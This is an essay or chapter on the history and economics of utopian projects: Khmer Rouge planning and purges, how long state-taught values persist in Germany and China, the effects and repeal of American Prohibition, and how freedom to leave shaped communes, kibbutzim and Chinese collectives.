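All this depended on rice. The Four-Year Plan that the leaders drew up in 1976 called for an average of three tons of unhusked rice per hectare, though Cambodian farmers had grown little more than one ton before the war. The surplus would pay for machinery and later for industry. The plan allotted each person roughly 300 kilograms of rice a year and scheduled dessert twice a week in 1977 and daily by 1979. But the leaders had no evidence that the land could produce so much. District officials who were afraid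 to report a shortfall sent away rice that their own people needed, and many workers lived on thin rice soup.

In 2015, the demographer Patrick Heuveline published the most careful estimate of deaths under the Khmer Rouge. Nobody knows exactly how many people lived in Cambodia before or after the regime, so he ran thousands of simulations with different plausible assumptions about births, migration and ordinary deaths. The median result was about 1.9 million more deaths than normal, roughly a fifth of the population, and 95 percent of the results fell between 1.2 and 2.8 million. People died of hunger, disease and exhaustion as well as by execution.

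The Khmer Rouge ruled Cambodia for less than four years, too short to show whether their methods could have changed a generation of children. Adults quickly went back to much of their old life. When Vietnamese troops drove out the regime in January 1979, Cambodians set off across the country to find their relatives. They traded in markets, using rice and gold until a new government issued money the next year. They also began to reopen the monasteries.

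### When failure proves sabotage

The leaders in Phnom Penh knew something had gone wrong. Ieng Thirith, the minister of social affairs, visited the northwest in 1976 and found sick and homeless people working in distant fields, including the old, the pregnant and mothers with babies. She later told the journalist Elizabeth Becker that the prime minister had given orders against this. She concluded that enemy agents had infiltrated the movement, not that officials had driven people so hard in order to meet the targets.

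Her reasoning fits what Lifton calls the demand for purity, which he found in Chinese thought reform. A movement that makes this demand divides the world into the pure and the impure, and holds that people can become completely pure by ridding themselves of every bad influence. Nobody ever does, so there is always more impurity to find. If the leaders also regard their plan as beyond question, they have to blame a poor harvest on someone rather than on the plan.

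In late 1976 Pol Pot, the prime minister, told Party officials that the Party had a sickness inside it and that they had to expose it. The next year the leaders purged the northwest and brought in officials from another region, who faced the same targets. Interrogators at S-21, a secret prison in the capital, tortured people until they admitted working for the CIA, the KGB or Vietnam and named accomplices. The police then arrested those people, whose confessions seemed to confirm the plot. More than 12,000 prisoners passed through S-21, and only a handful survived.

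Stalin had also blamed hunger on sabotage, but S-21's methods were closer to those of the Chinese prisons, with long written confessions that went through many drafts. Father Luca's captors in China wanted to make him a better man by their standards, and eventually let him go. But at S-21 a confession only supplied evidence for more arrests, and the guards then killed the prisoner.

This way of thinking also prevents leaders from learning whether people's values have changed. They take workers' praise for the new life as a sign of success, although the workers may be afraid, and they blame complaints on hidden enemies. Surveys conducted after such regimes fell, or when people faced no threats, are therefore much better evidence than anything officials recorded at the time.

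### East Germans and the welfare state

Germany offers the best-known test, because the Allies divided it after 1945 and its two halves lived under very different systems until 1990. In *Good bye Lenin (or not?)*, Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln (2006) used a large survey that followed the same households over time. In 1997 and 2002 it included questions about who should provide financial security for the unemployed, the sick, the old, families and people who need care. East Germans were more likely than West Germans to want the state to take the main responsibility, even though forty-five years of dictatorship might have turned them against it.

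In 1997, the difference was about 15 to 18 percentage points, after allowing for income, age, education and work. It was larger among older people, who had lived under Communism longer. By 2002 it had shrunk by 4 to 6 points. Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln estimated that at that rate it would almost vanish within 20 to 40 years, mostly because individuals were changing their minds and partly because older people were dying.

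The gap then shrank more slowly. When the survey was repeated in 2017, 48 percent of East Germans and 35 percent of West Germans thought that the state should be mainly responsible for families' financial security. Only on unemployment had views clearly continued to converge since 2002, and that was mainly because younger people had replaced older ones; individuals had almost stopped changing their minds. At the new pace, the remaining gap on care for the sick would take nearly another century to close. West Germans had also moved towards the East German view.

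The difference also appears among people who never lived in East Germany's dictatorship. Among those born between 1990 and 1999, people with at least one East German parent were more likely to want the state to support families and the old. Being born in the east themselves made no clear difference. The sample was small (fewer than 900 people), and most children of East Germans grew up in the east, so the influence of parents is hard to separate from that of place. Still, young people's opinions closely matched their parents', which suggests that parents passed them on.

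Economic historians have questioned whether Communism caused the original gap. *The Separation and Reunification of Germany* (Becker, Mergele and Woessmann, 2020) shows that the two regions already differed in many ways before the Second World War, and that about a fifth of East Germans fled west before the Berlin Wall went up in 1961. If those who left most disliked a strong state, the East would have become more favourable to it without anyone changing their mind. Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln had answered this kind of objection by arguing that differences due to migration would not fade in the same individuals over time, whereas these differences did. That reply is weaker now that the fading has nearly stopped, since migration could explain some of what remains. Migration would less easily explain why the gap was widest among people who had lived longest under Communism.

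The shock of reunification may also have played a part. Many East Germans lost their jobs in the 1990s, and people in regions with high unemployment, whether they grew up in the East or the West, want more from the state. Controlling for regional unemployment reduces the East German effect but does not remove it.

It is also uncertain how Communism changed people's views. Schools and television taught East Germans that society, more than individual effort, decides who succeeds, and many still believed this in the 1990s. But people may also come to expect whatever services they have always had. East Germans who said they had joined the protests of 1989 and 1990 had rejected the government's ideology, or at least its rule, but they kept some of the expectations it had created. On most of the questions, even they favoured state support more than West Germans did.

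### Chinese textbooks and Chinese families

Between 2004 and 2010, Chinese provinces introduced new high-school textbooks at different times, with lessons that the government had openly designed to shape students' political views. *Curriculum and ideology* (Cantoni, Chen and colleagues, 2017) uses this timing to separate the effect of teaching from the other effects of living under a government. If one province adopted the books for students entering in 2007 and another for those entering in 2008, the 2007 entrants in both provinces had grown up in the same country at the same time but studied different books. Comparing students who entered earlier shows whether the two provinces already differed.

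VoxEU's *Curriculum and ideology* describes a survey of nearly 2,000 Peking University undergraduates from 29 provinces. Those who had used the new books were more likely to see China's political system as democratic and to trust government officials, and they were more sceptical of free markets. This is strong evidence that lessons changed what students said, but weaker evidence about what they valued, because the students were among the best exam-takers in the country and had recently studied the approved answers. Cantoni and colleagues found mixed evidence of changes in behaviour. The survey also does not show whether the views lasted into middle age.

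A study of German attitudes suggests that the views a regime teaches can outlast it. The economists Nico Voigtländer and Hans-Joachim Voth (2015) used surveys from 1996 and 2006 to compare Germans who grew up at different times. Half a century after the Nazi regime fell, committed antisemites were two to three times as common among those who had grown up under it as in the whole population. The effect was greatest in districts where antisemitic parties had done well before 1914. Nazi schools and youth groups seem to have worked best where they repeated what children were already likely to hear from adults.

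A state has a harder task when it contradicts the family. The Chinese Communists took the land of landlords and rich peasants around 1950, and during the Cultural Revolution they closed schools and persecuted people with the wrong class background. Alberto Alesina, Marlon Seror, David Yang and colleagues traced these families in a 2020 paper, *Persistence through Revolutions*. The policies removed most of the old elite's advantage for a generation, but the elite's grandchildren now earn about 16 percent more than other people and have about 11 percent more years of schooling. They are also more individualistic and favourable to markets, less bothered by inequality, and more likely to believe that hard work brings success.

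The grandchildren may hold these values partly because they succeeded, since people who do well often think that effort pays. Families also passed on skills and useful connections, so the grandchildren's higher incomes alone are weak evidence about their beliefs. Even so, the pattern suggests that the state did not succeed in making everyone think alike. It could not easily control what the grandparents told their children at home, even after taking their land.

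### Which values moved

Opinions about what governments should do changed most, and schooling and long habit changed them more than intense pressure on individuals did. East Germans' expectations of the welfare state have lasted more than a quarter of a century and have begun to pass to their children. The same was true of national identity in Tanzania, which schools did much to shape. Thought reform put far more pressure on each person, but the convictions it produced in Westerners usually faded within a few years of their release.

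Religion changed too, though not everywhere. About nine in ten East Germans belonged to a church in 1950, and fewer than one in three did by 1989. The state had made it harder for church members to get a good education or career, and had persuaded most families to replace confirmation with a secular ceremony for fourteen-year-olds. Few people returned to the churches after 1990. Neighbouring Poland also had a Communist government for four decades, but its Catholic Church kept its own institutions and was closely tied to national feeling, and most people stayed Catholic.

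Trotsky and Mao wanted the new man to willingly put others before himself. Believing that the state should look after the poor does not require this. In the 1990s, the economists Axel Ockenfels and Joachim Weimann tested how willing East and West Germans were to give, using a game for three strangers. Each player had a two-in-three chance of winning ten marks, and decided in advance how much of any winnings to give to players who lost. East Germans promised less than West Germans. Other researchers repeated the game about twenty years after reunification, with students who had been small children when the Wall fell, and the East Germans still gave less.

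## What American Prohibition achieved and cost

Unlike the people whom Communist governments tried to remake, Americans had a say over Prohibition, at least through the legislators they elected. Camilo García-Jimeno's 2011 draft of *The Political Economy of Moral Conflict*, an economic study of the period, reports that almost 80 percent of American counties already had some form of prohibition just before the Eighteenth Amendment extended it to the whole country. In the House, 140 Democrats and 138 Republicans voted for the amendment. Opponents could campaign against Prohibition for as long as it lasted.

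### What the law allowed

The amendment, which the states ratified in January 1919, outlawed the trade in "intoxicating" liquor, including imports and exports. It did not ban buying or drinking liquor, and it did not define "intoxicating". Congress did that in October with the Volstead Act, which set the limit at 0.5 percent alcohol. Skeptic's *Did Prohibition Really Work?*, a reprint of a 2006 article by the historian Jack Blocker, points out that legislators had therefore approved the amendment without knowing how strict it would be. Brewers had expected beer of moderate strength to stay legal. Many supporters were "drinking drys", who wanted to close the saloons but saw nothing wrong with their own drinking.

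The Volstead Act also had large exceptions. People could keep liquor at home for their families and guests, doctors could prescribe it, and congregations could use sacramental wine. Levine and Reinarman (1991), in *From Prohibition to Regulation*, add that many people certified themselves as ministers or rabbis and handed out large quantities of "sacramental" wine.

### The drinker or the trade

The political scientist Mark Schrad argues that prohibitionists opposed the liquor trade, not drinkers. In his book *Smashing the Liquor Machine*, reviewed in Christianity Today (2021), he calls their movement "a progressive shield" for poor and oppressed people against exploitation. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Toasting Prohibition's centennial by debunking some myths* (2017) makes the same case, quoting a prohibitionist who justified the liquor laws on the same grounds as laws against selling rotten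 meat and impure milk. The exception for drinking at home supports Schrad's argument, as does the fact that the Anti-Saloon League, which led the campaign, did not ask its own members to give up alcohol.

Two critical reviews, *Smashed stereotypes or revisionist reveries?* in The Critic and *The Fuzzy Moral Line Between Drinkers and Bartenders* in Reason, question whether anyone can separate the trade from the drinker so neatly. The comparison with meat shows the difficulty, because butchers could obey the law by selling better meat to the same customers, while brewers could not comply with the Volstead Act by improving their beer.

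The movement's leaders also expected the law to change people. They thought habitual drinkers would die off while a new generation grew up sober, and by 1901 they had persuaded every state to require temperance lessons in schools. Levine and Reinarman call them "utopian moralists" who believed that ending the liquor trade would solve most of the country's social problems. When Prohibition began, the preacher Billy Sunday told 10,000 people that the slums would soon be a memory and that prisons would become factories. Schrad is probably right that many supporters hated the saloon keeper more than the drinker, but they still wanted a country where people did not drink.

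### How much less people drank

Nobody recorded illegal sales, so researchers have to estimate drinking from its effects. In 1991 the economists Jeffrey Miron and Jeffrey Zwiebel used deaths from cirrhosis and from alcoholism, arrests for drunkenness, and hospital admissions for alcoholic psychosis. They measured how each had varied with drinking when alcohol was legal, then used that relationship to estimate drinking during Prohibition. They concluded that drinking fell at first to about 30 percent of its pre-Prohibition level, then recovered within several years to 60 or 70 percent.

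Levine and Reinarman compiled figures for each kind of drink. Their figures for the Prohibition years rely partly on estimates that the economist Clark Warburton published in 1932. The amounts are in US gallons of pure alcohol per year for each person aged 15 or over.

| Year | Spirits | Wine | Beer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1910 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 1.5 | 2.6 |
| 1915 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 1.5 | 2.4 |
| 1925 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 1.4 |
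| 1930 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 1.5 |
| 1935 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 1.5 |
| 1945 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 1.1 | 2.0 |

Total alcohol consumption in 1930 was about 60 percent of its prewar level, close to Miron and Zwiebel's result. Almost all of the fall was in beer. Beer spoils and is bulky, while a gallon of spirits can hold up to fifteen times as much alcohol and is easier to hide. VoxEU's *Legalise it* compares Prohibition to a large tax, because it affected the price of alcohol more than its availability.

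Prohibition's share of the decline is less certain. American Heritage reports that cirrhosis deaths fell from 14.8 per 100,000 people in 1907 to 7.1 in 1920, so most of the drop came before national Prohibition could have had much effect. State laws do not seem to explain that earlier drop either. Dills (2004), in *Alcohol Prohibition and Cirrhosis*, compared states over time and found that state bans made little difference, while the national ban reduced cirrhosis deaths by 10 to 20 percent. Miron later became more sceptical. In *The Effect of Alcohol Prohibition on Alcohol Consumption*, he allowed for other influences on drinking and concluded that Prohibition had a modest effect and might even have increased consumption.

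Cirrhosis deaths are also an imperfect measure of drinking. They fall soon after heavy drinkers stop, because the liver partly recovers, but can take years to rise when people start drinking more. The low death rates of the late 1920s may therefore understate how much drinking had rebounded.

### Lives saved and lost

Blocker argues that Prohibition partly succeeded as a public health measure. It closed all of the roughly 1,300 breweries that made full-strength beer and cut the number of legal liquor shops and bars by 90 percent. Deaths from alcoholism rose again after the early 1920s but generally stayed below their earlier peaks. Americans' drinking did not return to its pre-Prohibition level until about 1970.

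Other countries achieved similar gains with milder laws. Levine and Reinarman report that cirrhosis deaths in Australia, where alcohol stayed legal, fell from about 9 per 100,000 people in 1912 to under 4 in 1933. Britain reduced drinking through strict regulation and collected taxes on what people still drank. Blocker may be right that Prohibition improved health, but these cases suggest that the United States could have had much of the benefit without a ban.

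Repeal gave economists a better way to measure the effects, because some counties allowed alcohol after 1933 and others did not. In *Infant Mortality and the Repeal of Federal Prohibition* (2021), Jacks, Pendakur and Shigeoka compared changes in infant deaths across these counties. Infant mortality rose by 4.0 percent in counties that allowed alcohol and by 4.7 percent in neighboring dry counties, whose residents could cross the border to buy alcohol. The estimates imply 26,960 additional infant deaths, or about 4,500 a year.

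Counties that voted for alcohol may have differed from others in ways that also affected babies. That objection is weaker for their dry neighbours, which had not chosen a change. The cause is harder to establish. Naked Capitalism's *Legalise It*, a reprint of the economists' VoxEU column, mentions some evidence that problem drinkers drank more during pregnancy but says there may be other explanations. *Later-Life Mortality and the Repeal of Federal Prohibition*, by the same economists and Anthony Wray, finds that repeal raised death rates between 1990 and 2004 by 3.3 percent among affected people born in the 1930s.

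Repeal also saved lives. Bootleggers often redistilled industrial alcohol to sell as drink, so in the mid-1920s the federal government ordered manufacturers to add much more methanol, a poison that redistilling hardly removes. *Urban Mortality and the Repeal of Federal Prohibition*, another paper by Jacks, Pendakur and Shigeoka, finds that deaths from accidents other than car crashes, a category that includes poisonings, fell by 11.6 percent in cities that allowed alcohol again. They still think repeal probably harmed public health overall at the time, because of the infant deaths.

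### Violence and unequal enforcement

In *The Political Economy of Moral Conflict*, García-Jimeno (2016) uses a model of how cities behaved to estimate that enforcing Prohibition raised the homicide rate by 15 percent. Simpler comparisons in the article's 2016 *Supplement* show no rise in homicide during a city's first years under Prohibition, and later increases that could be due to chance. Murders in American cities fell after repeal, from an average of 8.6 per 100,000 people in 1930–33 to 6.5 in 1934–36, but much else changed in those years. An earlier version of *Urban Mortality* linked repeal to a 14.7 percent drop in homicide, a result that the later summary does not include. Prohibition probably made cities more violent, but the exact size of the increase is unknown.

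Enforcement filled the federal courts. Prosecutions under the liquor laws rose from just over 100 per million people in 1920 to almost 500 in 1925, when they made up 80 percent of all federal criminal cases. Some courts held "bargain days", on which offenders pleaded guilty and paid a small fine. A federal commission reported in 1931 that rich people could usually buy pure liquor, while poorer people risked poison and were more likely to have their homes searched. In the South, officials enforced Prohibition mainly against black people, and some politicians there had supported it as a way to control them. This is hard to reconcile with Schrad's view of Prohibition as protection for the oppressed.

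### How communities learned the cost

García-Jimeno wanted to explain why so many people turned against Prohibition in only fourteen years. In his model, a voter's support depends on how strongly she objects morally to other people drinking, which is fixed, and on how she expects enforcement to affect crime, which can change with experience.

1. Each year a city's voters decide by majority how strictly to enforce the ban.
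2. Stricter enforcement reduces drinking but may also make the illegal trade more violent.
3. Voters see the year's homicide rate and revise their beliefs, allowing for the chance that it was just an unusual year.
4. They then choose a new level of enforcement.

In the 2011 draft, the extra crime due to Prohibition is θ × M × (1 − e^(−s)), where M is the size the illegal market would reach if nobody enforced the law, s is the strictness of enforcement, and θ is the number voters are trying to learn. If a city enforces the law strictly enough to eliminate half the market, the extra crime is half of θ × M, so a city with twice as many drinkers has twice as much extra crime. If a city does not enforce the law at all, s is zero and there is no extra crime, whatever θ is, so its voters learn nothing about how much crime enforcement would cause.

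The model fits the history in several ways. In the 66 cities with complete records, police spending rose for about the first ten years under Prohibition and then fell. Spending rose faster at first in cities with many Baptists and Methodists, who tended to favour the ban. In the average county, the share of votes against Prohibition rose by 13 percentage points between an early referendum and a later one. Most of the shift came in counties with more Catholics, Lutherans, Jews, immigrants and young adults, where bootleggers had a bigger market. Many of the other counties became more favourable to Prohibition.

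John D. Rockefeller Jr., a rich supporter of Prohibition, is a good example of what García-Jimeno means, because he turned against the law without changing his moral view. He still thought alcohol was harmful, but he had "slowly and reluctantly" concluded that the ban had increased both drinking and crime. If the usual estimates are right, he was wrong about drinking.

People seem to have learned slowly. The draft estimates that people in the average city at first expected enforcement to reduce crime, and that in 1929 they still expected this, though less than half as strongly. A version of the model without learning fits the data much worse. But this does not show that people were learning about crime, since they could also see corrupt officials and poisoned drinkers. The model also cannot show that moral views stayed the same, because García-Jimeno assumed that they did.

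### Repeal and state control

Blocker gives more weight to the Great Depression. In 1928, after eight years of bootlegging, voters elected Herbert Hoover, who supported Prohibition, over Al Smith, who opposed it. Campaigners for repeal made little progress until they could promise jobs and tax revenue. Federal taxes on spirits brought in $365 million in 1919 and less than $13 million in 1929. García-Jimeno found no clear link between a city's financial troubles and its votes on alcohol, but this is weak evidence against Blocker's view, since people in solvent cities also wanted work.

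Experience with the law can explain why support for Prohibition was weakening before the crash of 1929, and the Depression can explain why it then collapsed so quickly. New York repealed its own enforcement law in 1923, and Montana, Nevada and Wisconsin did the same before the crash. Ten more states followed in 1930 and 1931. Congress proposed repeal in February 1933 and legalized weak beer that spring to raise tax revenue. By 5 December, specially elected conventions in three quarters of the states had approved the Twenty-First Amendment.

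The Twenty-first Amendment left alcohol to the states. Rockefeller paid for a study, *Toward Liquor Control*, which recommended that states run the shops selling spirits, wine and stronger beer, so that nobody would profit from selling more. About 15 states copied its model law almost word for word. Most others licensed private sellers, and a few stayed dry. The licensing rules covered opening hours, dancing, and whether customers could sit at the bar. Levine and Reinarman find that sellers mostly obeyed these rules, because a licence was valuable and the state could take it away. They report that people drank no more in 1935 than in 1930.

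### What changed and what did not

Prohibition changed people's drinking more than their opinions of it. In the late 1930s, two fifths of Americans still wanted national prohibition. Many young people, whom the movement had hoped to raise sober, had come to see Prohibition as a symbol of a stuffy older generation. Blocker thinks Prohibition gave some people lasting sober habits, since 42 percent of Americans in a 1939 poll said they never drank. Without a similar poll from before 1920, nobody can tell how many of them had always abstained. Drinking gradually increased again as the economy recovered and alcohol became easy to buy, which suggests many people had cut down because of the law and the price.

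If the explanation from unaccountable power is right, voters should be able to stop a harmful plan sooner than subjects of a dictatorship could, and to a large extent American voters did. National repeal took almost fourteen years because it needed the same large majorities as the ban. But voters could weaken the law long before that by electing sheriffs and legislators who would not enforce it. One judge in Oklahoma, a dry state, said no candidate for sheriff could win if people knew he meant to enforce Prohibition.

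This protection depended on the vote, which most black Southerners did not have. Some of the damage also outlasted repeal. Brewminate's *Flappers, G-Men, and Prohibition's Legacies*, drawing on the historians Lisa McGirr and Michael Lerner, lists larger police forces, selective enforcement and a bigger prison system among the lasting results.

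## Whether freedom to leave makes utopias safer

American voters ended Prohibition for the whole country, but people who lose a vote, or never had one, can sometimes protect themselves by leaving. Social scientists use the term "exit" for the ability, in practice, to leave a community or scheme without losing too much. Where people have that ability, even a strict and mistaken idea of the good life should do limited harm, because only those who stay have to live by it.

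### From Mill to Nozick

In *On Liberty* (1859), Mill argued that people should be free to try "different experiments of living". He thought nobody knew enough to say in advance which ways of life were worth having, and that a life that suits one person can make another miserable. If people try different lives, others can watch the results and copy what works. Mill applied this to the Mormons. He strongly disapproved of their polygamy but opposed suppressing it by force, provided that they left other peoples alone and allowed "perfect freedom of departure" to anyone dissatisfied.

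The American philosopher Robert Nozick developed the idea in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He doubted that any one society could be best for people as different as the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein, the actress Elizabeth Taylor and the baseball player Yogi Berra. He asked readers to suppose that anyone could create a community by imagining it, and that its members could leave for communities they imagined themselves. Members would soon leave a founder who wanted everyone to worship him. A community would last only if all its members preferred it to any other they could imagine, so nobody could take more from the others than his presence was worth to them.

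Nozick's "framework for utopia" is a country where people can found, join and leave many kinds of community. A minimal state stops the communities from attacking one another or holding members captive. Each community can be as strict as its members will accept. Nozick thinks people are too complicated for anyone to design the best society in advance, so he prefers to let them try many communities and leave the ones they dislike.

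If freedom to leave works, it deals with all three proposed causes of the state projects' failure. An unhappy member can leave without having to put into words what is wrong. A founder who thinks her wishes are mistaken can't keep her, and he has no power over her once she has left. But the argument depends on people being able to tell when a way of life is bad for them, and being able to leave it. Nozick admitted that moving is difficult in the real world, and that some communities may try to keep their members ignorant of the alternatives.

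### Three American communes

Robert Owen, a Welsh textile manufacturer, believed that people's surroundings form their characters. In 1825 he bought the town of New Harmony, Indiana, and invited almost anyone to come and live in a new kind of society. About 900 people arrived, too few of them skilled farmers or craftsmen. They quarrelled over who was doing the work, adopted one constitution after another, and gave up common ownership in 1827. Owen lost most of his fortune. One resident, Josiah Warren, concluded that common property was the mistake and later helped found villages where people kept their own property. The experiment failed quickly and Warren learned from it, which is roughly what Mill hoped for.

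The Oneida Community, which the preacher John Humphrey Noyes founded in New York State in 1848, lasted much longer. About 300 people shared their property, and every man counted as the husband of every woman. Members took turns sitting in silence while others listed their faults. From 1869 a committee decided who could have children together. By the late 1870s many younger members wanted ordinary marriages. In 1879 Noyes fled to Canada because he feared prosecution for sex with underage girls, and the members gave up group marriage that year. In 1881 they turned the community into a company, which became famous for its cutlery.

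The Shakers, a Christian sect that came to America from England in 1774, had several thousand members by the 1840s. Because they were celibate, they depended on converts and on the orphans they took in, most of whom left when they grew up. A few Shakers still live in one village in Maine.

None of these communes caused anything like the suffering on Soviet or Chinese collective farms, although their rules were at least as strict. Freedom to leave probably explains part of the difference, but the communes were also small and had no army or police. Nozick's framework does less to explain which communities grew. Far more people bought Shaker chairs and garden seeds than wanted to live as Shakers, so outsiders mostly copied only parts of the experiment.

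### Why some communes lasted

In *Commitment and Community* (1972), the sociologist Rosabeth Moss Kanter compared 30 American communes founded between 1780 and 1860. She counted a commune as successful if it lasted at least 25 years, and nine did, including Oneida and the Shakers. These nine were more likely than the others to require members to give up pleasures such as alcohol or sex, to hand over their property with no refund if they left, and to loosen their ties with relatives outside. Many of the nine also had members confess their faults or accept public criticism, as Chinese thought reform later did.

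Several of these practices work partly by making it harder to leave. This is a problem for Nozick's argument, because a commune may then keep its members without giving them a better life. But Kanter's comparison cannot show that strict rules made communes last, since a commune that survives for decades also has more time to develop rules.

All nine of Kanter's long-lived communes were religious. Bader, Mencken and Parker (2006), in *Where Have All the Communes Gone?*, cite a study of 143 communes from 1776 to 1900, in which 63 percent of the religious communes but only 17 percent of the secular ones lasted ten years.

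One explanation is that demanding rules keep out people who want the benefits of a commune without doing their share. Someone who only wants free meals will probably not give up meat, coffee and sex to get them. Sosis and Bressler (2003), in *Cooperation and Commune Longevity*, tested this theory on 83 American communes of the nineteenth century. Religious communes that demanded more of their members tended to last longer, but such demands made no clear difference in secular communes.

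This result is a problem for the simplest version of the theory, because giving up coffee should discourage idlers whether or not the rule is religious. Perhaps believers accept a sacred rule without asking whether it works, while members of a secular commune want to know what the rule is for. *Cost do not Explain Trust among Secular Groups* (2018) similarly reports no link in 11 modern secular groups, including four American college fraternities, which demand a lot from their members.

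Religion may matter less for communes today. Bader and his co-authors traced 454 modern American communes listed in a 1995 directory and found that 85 had closed by 2000. The survival rate was 86 percent for religious communes and 78 percent for the others, but religion had no clear effect once they allowed for other differences. Larger and older communes were more likely to survive, and communes that owned their land had about two and a half times the odds of surviving. Joining fees, shared income and shared meals made no clear difference.

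The study may understate the importance of religion. The religious communes were about three and a half years older on average, so if religion had helped them reach that age, controlling for age would hide part of its effect. The researchers also left out 96 communes they could not trace, many of which had probably closed. The directory listed only groups that let members leave, so the researchers could not compare them with groups that didn't.

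How long a commune survives is a poor measure of how well its members lived. One commune in California reported closing because its land was sold, and another because it lost key members to "personal and family demands". People may have lived well in both places until then. By contrast, the Oneida commune's cutlery company lasted for more than a century after the commune's members gave up sharing property and spouses.

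### How the kibbutz kept its members

Kibbutz members shared their income equally but could leave whenever they liked, so the highest earners had the most reason to go. Yet most kibbutzim kept equal sharing for generations.

The economist Ran Abramitzky explains the kibbutz partly as insurance. According to Stanford Magazine's *Farm Report*, he saw that joining one could make sense even for selfish people, especially early settlers, who faced many unknowns. In some early settlements, malaria could keep half the workers in bed on a given day. Young people who did not yet know which of them would be healthy or skilled could all gain by agreeing to share. Problems arose later, when the luckier ones learned how much they could earn elsewhere.

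Abramitzky (2007), in *The Limits of Equality*, argues that common property kept many kibbutz members from leaving. Members owned nothing privately, not even their houses, and anyone who left gave up his share of what the kibbutz owned. Suppose, for illustration, that one member could earn 140 a year outside and another 60. If they pool their earnings, each gets 100, and the first would earn more by leaving. If the kibbutz also has enough wealth to give each of them 40 a year, both get 140 and he has no financial reason to go. If that income falls to 20 each, equal sharing gives him only 120. The kibbutz must then either lose him or pay him 140 and the other member 100.

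A crisis in the late 1980s allowed Abramitzky to test this. A government programme against inflation unexpectedly left some kibbutzim much poorer than others, and new regulations stopped them from borrowing from one another. He found that the richer ones lost fewer members and stayed more equal. Kibbutzim with a stronger socialist ideology also stayed more equal, but wealth explained more of the difference. Between 1983 and 1995 over 20 percent of members left, and educated and skilled people were the most likely to leave. By 2004 only about 15 percent of kibbutzim still shared income fully.

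Wealthy kibbutzim may also have had better managers or more pleasant surroundings, so what members would have lost by leaving may not explain the whole difference. Still, the evidence suggests that members' freedom to leave limited how much equality a kibbutz could demand. This limit also gave kibbutzim a reason to restrict that freedom. For many years they discouraged higher education, which would have made it easier for members to find work elsewhere. If a member stayed because she had no savings or qualifications, her staying was weak evidence that she thought the kibbutz was a good place to live.

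However, kibbutzim changed the ideal when it became too hard to sustain. Most now let members keep part of what they earn while still supporting those who earn little. They had also given up children's houses by the 1990s, after many parents insisted on having their children at home. In both cases members could vote as well as leave, so the freedom to leave was only part of the pressure for change.

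### Lin's theory of Chinese farming

Lin (1990) makes the boldest claim about exit, arguing in *Collectivization and China's Agricultural Crisis in 1959-1961* that Chinese farming collapsed mainly because peasants lost the right to withdraw from their collectives in the autumn of 1958. Lin and Yang stress in *On the Causes of China's Agricultural Crisis and the Great Leap Famine* that this theory explains the fall in output, and that the famine needs a separate explanation.

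Lin argues that because farm work is hard to supervise, a collective depends on an unwritten agreement to work hard. Members will keep this agreement only if they have something to lose by breaking it. A game with two farmers and invented payoffs shows how freedom to leave might affect whether they keep it.

| What the farmers do | Payoff each season |
|---|---|
| Both work hard together | 10 each |
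| One shirks while the other works | 13 for the shirker, 3 for the worker |
| Both shirk | 6 each |
| Each farms alone | 8 each |

If they work together for only one season, each does better by shirking, whatever the other does, so both shirk and get 6. If they expect to work together for many seasons, each can threaten to punish the other for shirking. Whether the threat works depends on how much they care about the future, which economists measure with a discount factor, δ. If δ is 0.9, a payoff of 10 next season is worth 9 now. A payoff of 1 in every future season, starting with the next, is worth δ/(1 − δ) now.

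1. Suppose the farmers can leave, and that if one shirks, the other responds by farming alone from then on. The shirker gains 3 once (13 instead of 10) and then loses 2 every season (8 instead of 10). He will keep working if 2δ/(1 − δ) is at least 3, which means δ must be at least 0.6.
2. Suppose they cannot leave, and that if one shirks, the other responds by shirking from then on. The shirker still gains 3 once, but now he loses 4 every season (6 instead of 10). He will keep working if 4δ/(1 − δ) is at least 3, so δ needs to be only 3/7, or about 0.43.

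In this game, the right to leave makes cooperation harder, because farming alone is a milder punishment than being stuck in a team where nobody works. This is the objection that Dong and Dow (1993) raised in *Does Free Exit Reduce Shirking in Production Teams?*

Lin's case therefore rests on his claim that the loss of exit turned a repeated game into one played only once. If it did, the farmers would have no future cooperation to protect, and both would shirk. But villagers who could not leave still worked beside the same neighbours every season, so if anything they had more reason to expect the game to continue.

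Lin replied in 1993 that some people would rather shirk in a collective than work hard in it, and would do worst of all on their own. Suppose one man dislikes work enough that a season in which everyone shirks is worth 11 to him, but he would get only 4 by farming alone. His other payoffs are the same as before. He prefers 11 to 10, so his partner can't punish him by shirking, and without exit he will never work hard. If his partner can leave, he risks dropping to 4, and a δ of one third is enough to keep him working. Both sides can therefore be right about different farmers, and Lin thought that any large collective would include some like this man.

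The original game also shows that exit can make people safer even when it makes cooperation harder. If cooperation breaks down, farmers get 8 if they can leave and 6 if they cannot. Those who cannot leave could get much less if the state also takes their crop.

### The evidence for Lin's theory

Laboratory experiments support both sides. In *Voluntary versus Enforced Team Effort*, pairs chose how much effort to make in each of 30 rounds. When they could choose between individual and team pay, they often chose team pay, although theory predicted that selfish players would not. People who had to accept team pay cooperated significantly less. This fits Lin's view, but pairs that were already cooperating well were also more likely to choose team pay, so the threat of leaving may not have made anyone work harder. Gaudeul, Crosetto and Riener (2017) concluded from a different experiment that easier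 exit encourages people to focus on their own interests instead of sustaining their contributions over the long term.

Lin and his co-author point out that farm productivity in China, meaning output relative to the land, labour and other resources used, fell suddenly in 1959 and stayed low until 1978. The government had gone back to organizing work in small teams long before then, so they argue that the huge size of the communes cannot explain the fall. After 1978 families began farming separately again, and two studies estimate that this raised productivity by 20 and 32 percent.

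These gains are weaker evidence than they seem. They come from comparing collective farms with family farms, so they do not show how a collective that people could leave would have performed. Hsing (1990) writes in *Collectivism and Productivity in Rural Development* that the government also raised crop prices and let families grow a wider range of crops. Hsing thinks there is too little evidence to blame collective farming itself for poor work incentives, and notes that farm output grew by 3.2 percent a year between 1952 and 1974. That growth does not rule out low productivity, because collectives also used more fertilizer and machinery.

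Li (2011), in *Efficiency of Agriculture Collectivization*, rejects Lin's explanation and blames the state's control of prices and production plans. On this view, peasants shirked because those controls made extra work hardly worth the effort. A right to leave the collective would not have changed that unless peasants could also escape the controls.

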